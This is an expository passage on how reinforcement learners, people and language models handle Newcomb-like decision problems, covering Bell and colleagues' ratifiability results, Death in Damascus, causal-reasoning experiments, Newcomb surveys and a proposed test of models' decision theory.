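*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this question by studying settings where rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one example, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, some drivers will cut them off. The random trial doesn't measure this effect, because it only compares driving styles on individual days, when other drivers don't know which one the car is using.

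Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action. They move each estimate towards the rewards they receive for that action. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explore.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, but not which action it will draw, and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average and two-boxing 5 + 10p. An agent that takes one box with probability p earns

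p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At every value of p, the learner gets 5 more reward from two-boxing than from one-boxing, so it takes both boxes more often. Its average reward falls from 7.5 to 5 as it moves from an even mixture to always taking both. The learner reaches CDT's recommendation without using a do-operator or a causal diagram, because it compares the rewards of the two actions while its policy, and therefore the prediction, stays nearly the same.

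Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let q_π(a) be the true value of action a for an agent with policy π. If the learner's policy settles on π, then

π(a) > 0 only if q_π(a) is the highest value of any action

so π is ratifiable. (They treat the policy as the decision and the drawn action as the act.) The theorem requires that the learner eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Three common algorithms, including Q-learning, meet the second condition if they never stop exploring, their learning rates are suitable and the rewards change continuously with the policy.

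A learner that explores too little can settle on a different policy. If it happens to start by taking one box, earns 10 and never tries taking both, it may keep one-boxing forever. That policy is optimal here, but the learner keeps it only because it doesn't know what two-boxing would earn.

The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees the action the agent actually draws, including exploratory ones, the learner receives high rewards after one-boxing and low rewards after two-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can represent this version, and an ordinary learner will then take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified algorithms reach the solution with maximum expected utility in Newcomb's problem, which in Nozick's original presentation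 means one-boxing. The same kind of learner can therefore look causal or evidential, depending on its environment.

Copies of a learner raise the same issue. If two copies draw their moves independently from the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both copies to follow it. In the earlier twin dilemma, such copies can settle only on defection. If the copies instead share their random numbers, they always make the same move, so they learn to cooperate.

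Ratifiability doesn't guarantee the best result even when the copies have no conflict of interest. Suppose each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because an agent whose copy always chooses *b* would get nothing by choosing *a*. Choosing *a* with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it gives each copy only 2/3 on average.

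### A learner that never settles

In *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by forecasting where the agent will be, and the agent dies if they are in the same city. Bell and colleagues value survival at 10 and death at 0. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability d, Death goes there with the same probability, so Damascus is worth 10(1 − d) and Aleppo is worth 10d. The two are equal only at d = 0.5, which is the only ratifiable policy and the best one, with an average value of 5.

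Consider a learner that goes to its favourite city 90 per cent of the time and to the other 10 per cent. Its favourite is always worth 1 and the other city 9. Suppose it starts with estimates of 6 for Damascus and 4 for Aleppo, and that after each visit it moves the estimate halfway to the city's current average reward. (Real rewards would be 0 or 10, but averages make the pattern easier to follow.)

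| Favourite, and city visited | Average reward | New estimate for Damascus | New estimate for Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Aleppo | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Damascus | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Aleppo | 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The favourite changes after every visit. An exploratory visit to the other city earns 9 on average, which makes that city look better and can also change the favourite. The learner averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and if it explores less over time, its average falls towards 0. Tossing a coin would average 5, but a learner of this type can't do that because it always has a favourite. How often it visits each city may still settle over time, even though its policy never does.

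A *softmax* learner can mix more evenly, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A setting called the temperature controls how random its choices are, and the learner lowers it over time. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The learner reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

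Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners cannot settle, because they learn to move away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it. They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper becomes the best reply. The agent moves to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The learners kept cycling in simulations, but Bell and colleagues have not proved that they always will. Always playing rock would earn 0, because every game would be a draw, while the only ratifiable policy, an even mixture, averages −3.

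A learner can avoid these problems by assigning values to whole policies, recording that a policy of taking one box earns 10 and a policy of taking both earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider. This may be hard when there are many policies, judging by the count in the previous section. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions at the time and not to its policy.

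### Do people treat their choices as interventions?

A learner with a world model can also simulate what would have happened if it had acted differently. Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that people need to do this to work out which of their past actions led to a reward. A chess player who wants to know whether an early sacrifice won her the game has to imagine not making it. Rehn suggests that people therefore come to model themselves as able to choose independently of prior causes, which would lead them to causal projection. The argument is speculative. Someone who imagines a different choice must still decide what else to imagine as different, and causal and evidential projection differ on that point.

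*The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) similarly proposes that people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. A person who reasons this way ignores what her choice reveals.

*Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments on this theory. The first two compared the influence of causal structure with that of the statistical relation between actions and outcomes, and participants chose according to the causal structure. The kitten problem shows why the two can favor different choices. Petting and illness could be equally correlated whether petting transmits the parasite or the parasite causes petting, but avoiding petting protects people only if petting transmits the parasite. In the other two experiments, participants treated choices and interventions similarly, and the results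 suggested that they used causal models to infer what outcomes to expect.

These results support causal projection as a description of how people choose when they understand the causal structure. Early tests of the theory mostly gave participants that structure, which makes a causal answer easier to find. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues cite later work as showing that people can also learn and revise causal knowledge while making a series of decisions.

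One exception is self-deception, which resembles the self-delusion described earlier. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss it as an example of faulty causal inference in choice. A man worried about his heart might force himself to run up the stairs because healthy people do, and then feel reassured. Sloman describes another exception in the abstract of a 2014 talk, *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment*. When people suppose that an event had been different, they generally revise their beliefs about its effects but not its causes, but they sometimes break this rule to keep a conditional statement true.

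People who intervene correctly may still forecast badly. *Causal reasoning in decision making* (Saito and Shimazaki, 2010) describes a theory by Hagmayer and Sloman in which people draw inferences from the structure of a causal model and disregard its numbers. Someone who reasoned this way about the kitten could badly misjudge how common infection is, though, as shown earlier, this error would not change her choice.

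People showed a related weakness in the category-learning experiments in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*. Participants learned the causal structure of unfamiliar categories and then judged how likely various features were. They ignored relevant variables and failed to average over hidden ones. Their judgements came closer to the correct probabilities when the experimenters told them whether alternative causes were present. Causal and evidential projection both average over the hidden state, so people may compute neither one exactly.

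### One box or two?

People's answers to Newcomb's problem, however, seem to reflect evidential projection, since most respondents in several older surveys chose one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews these surveys.

| Respondents | Number | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
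| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% |

The magazine's readers chose to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. The two experiments were small. The 1992 experiment had only 40 participants, so its result is consistent with a true share between about 50 and 80 per cent.

One-boxing also doesn't show that a person uses evidential projection. Someone who believes that her choice affects the earlier prediction will take one box under CDT too, because in her causal diagram one-boxing causes the box to be filled. MacCrimmon and Larson may not have ruled out this belief. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule it out by making the predictor a computer program that worked from a database of earlier choices. They attributed the remaining one-boxing to *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if they could influence the past without believing that they can. An evidential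 theorist would object that the participants may instead have treated their choice as evidence.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies. Most participants took one box in the first, but most took both in the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation. The paper suggests that people become more likely to take both boxes as it becomes harder to explain the predictor's success by backwards causation. If so, many of the earlier one-boxers were probably making causal projections from a mistaken diagram. But the evidence for this is a comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways.

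The paper also looked for a distinction that causal theorists consider central, between what people would prefer to learn they had chosen and what they would prefer to choose. A two-boxer who woke up with no memory of her choice should hope to learn that she had taken one box, since she would then almost certainly be rich. The two-boxers in these studies did not make this distinction, so they reached CDT's answer without the reasoning that causal theorists use to defend it. Professional philosophers are more divided than the magazine's readers were. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers that the paper cites, about 40 per cent accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31 per cent towards one-boxing.

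### What can a language model's answer show?

Researchers can put the same questions to language models. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions had an answer that all decision theorists would accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. Others asked for the model's view on a disputed choice. Views varied considerably between models, but each model's views were consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour EDT. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are now historical. They also concern only the models' answers, which may differ from how the models forecast and act.

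A model can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem because many people whose writing it learned from recommended it. It can also explain the evidential calculation correctly and then defect against a copy of itself in a game without forecasting the copy's move. A model that cooperates may only have learned that cooperative answers please people.

An experiment could separate some of these possibilities with two versions of the twin dilemma, one in which the twins match 60 per cent of the time and one in which they match 90 per cent. These rates lie on either side of the 75 per cent threshold worked out earlier, so a model that follows EDT should defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. One that follows CDT should defect in both, and one that cooperates out of habit should cooperate in both. The experimenters would have to tell the model the match rates and that neither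 player's move affects the other's.

This would test how a model chooses when it has the probabilities. To test its forecasts, the experimenters would leave out the match rate and ask the model how likely its copy is to cooperate, once supposing that the model cooperates and once supposing that it defects. Equal answers would suggest a causal projection, and different answers would suggest an evidential one. The experimenters could then compare these answers with the model's moves in real games played for points, since a model may state one forecast and act on another. Even if the answers and moves were consistent, they would not show how the model chose its moves, because it could have learned the right response to each game without computing a forecast.

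A model's training may also indicate which kind of projection it will use. Where human raters score a model's written advice without seeing what follows from it, Oesterheld's analysis implies that the model will learn the raters' decision theory. Where the score is the actual payoff of a game, what the model learns depends on the learning algorithm. Developers often use *policy-gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that earn more than average. Bell and colleagues did not analyse these methods, but we can work out what a simple one would do in their version of Newcomb's problem. If the model takes one box with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p and the average is 5 + 5p, so one-boxing is below average whenever p is less than 1. The method therefore makes the model take both boxes more often, even though taking one box more often would raise its average reward. If the predictor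 foresaw each answer the model actually gave, the same method would teach it to take one box.
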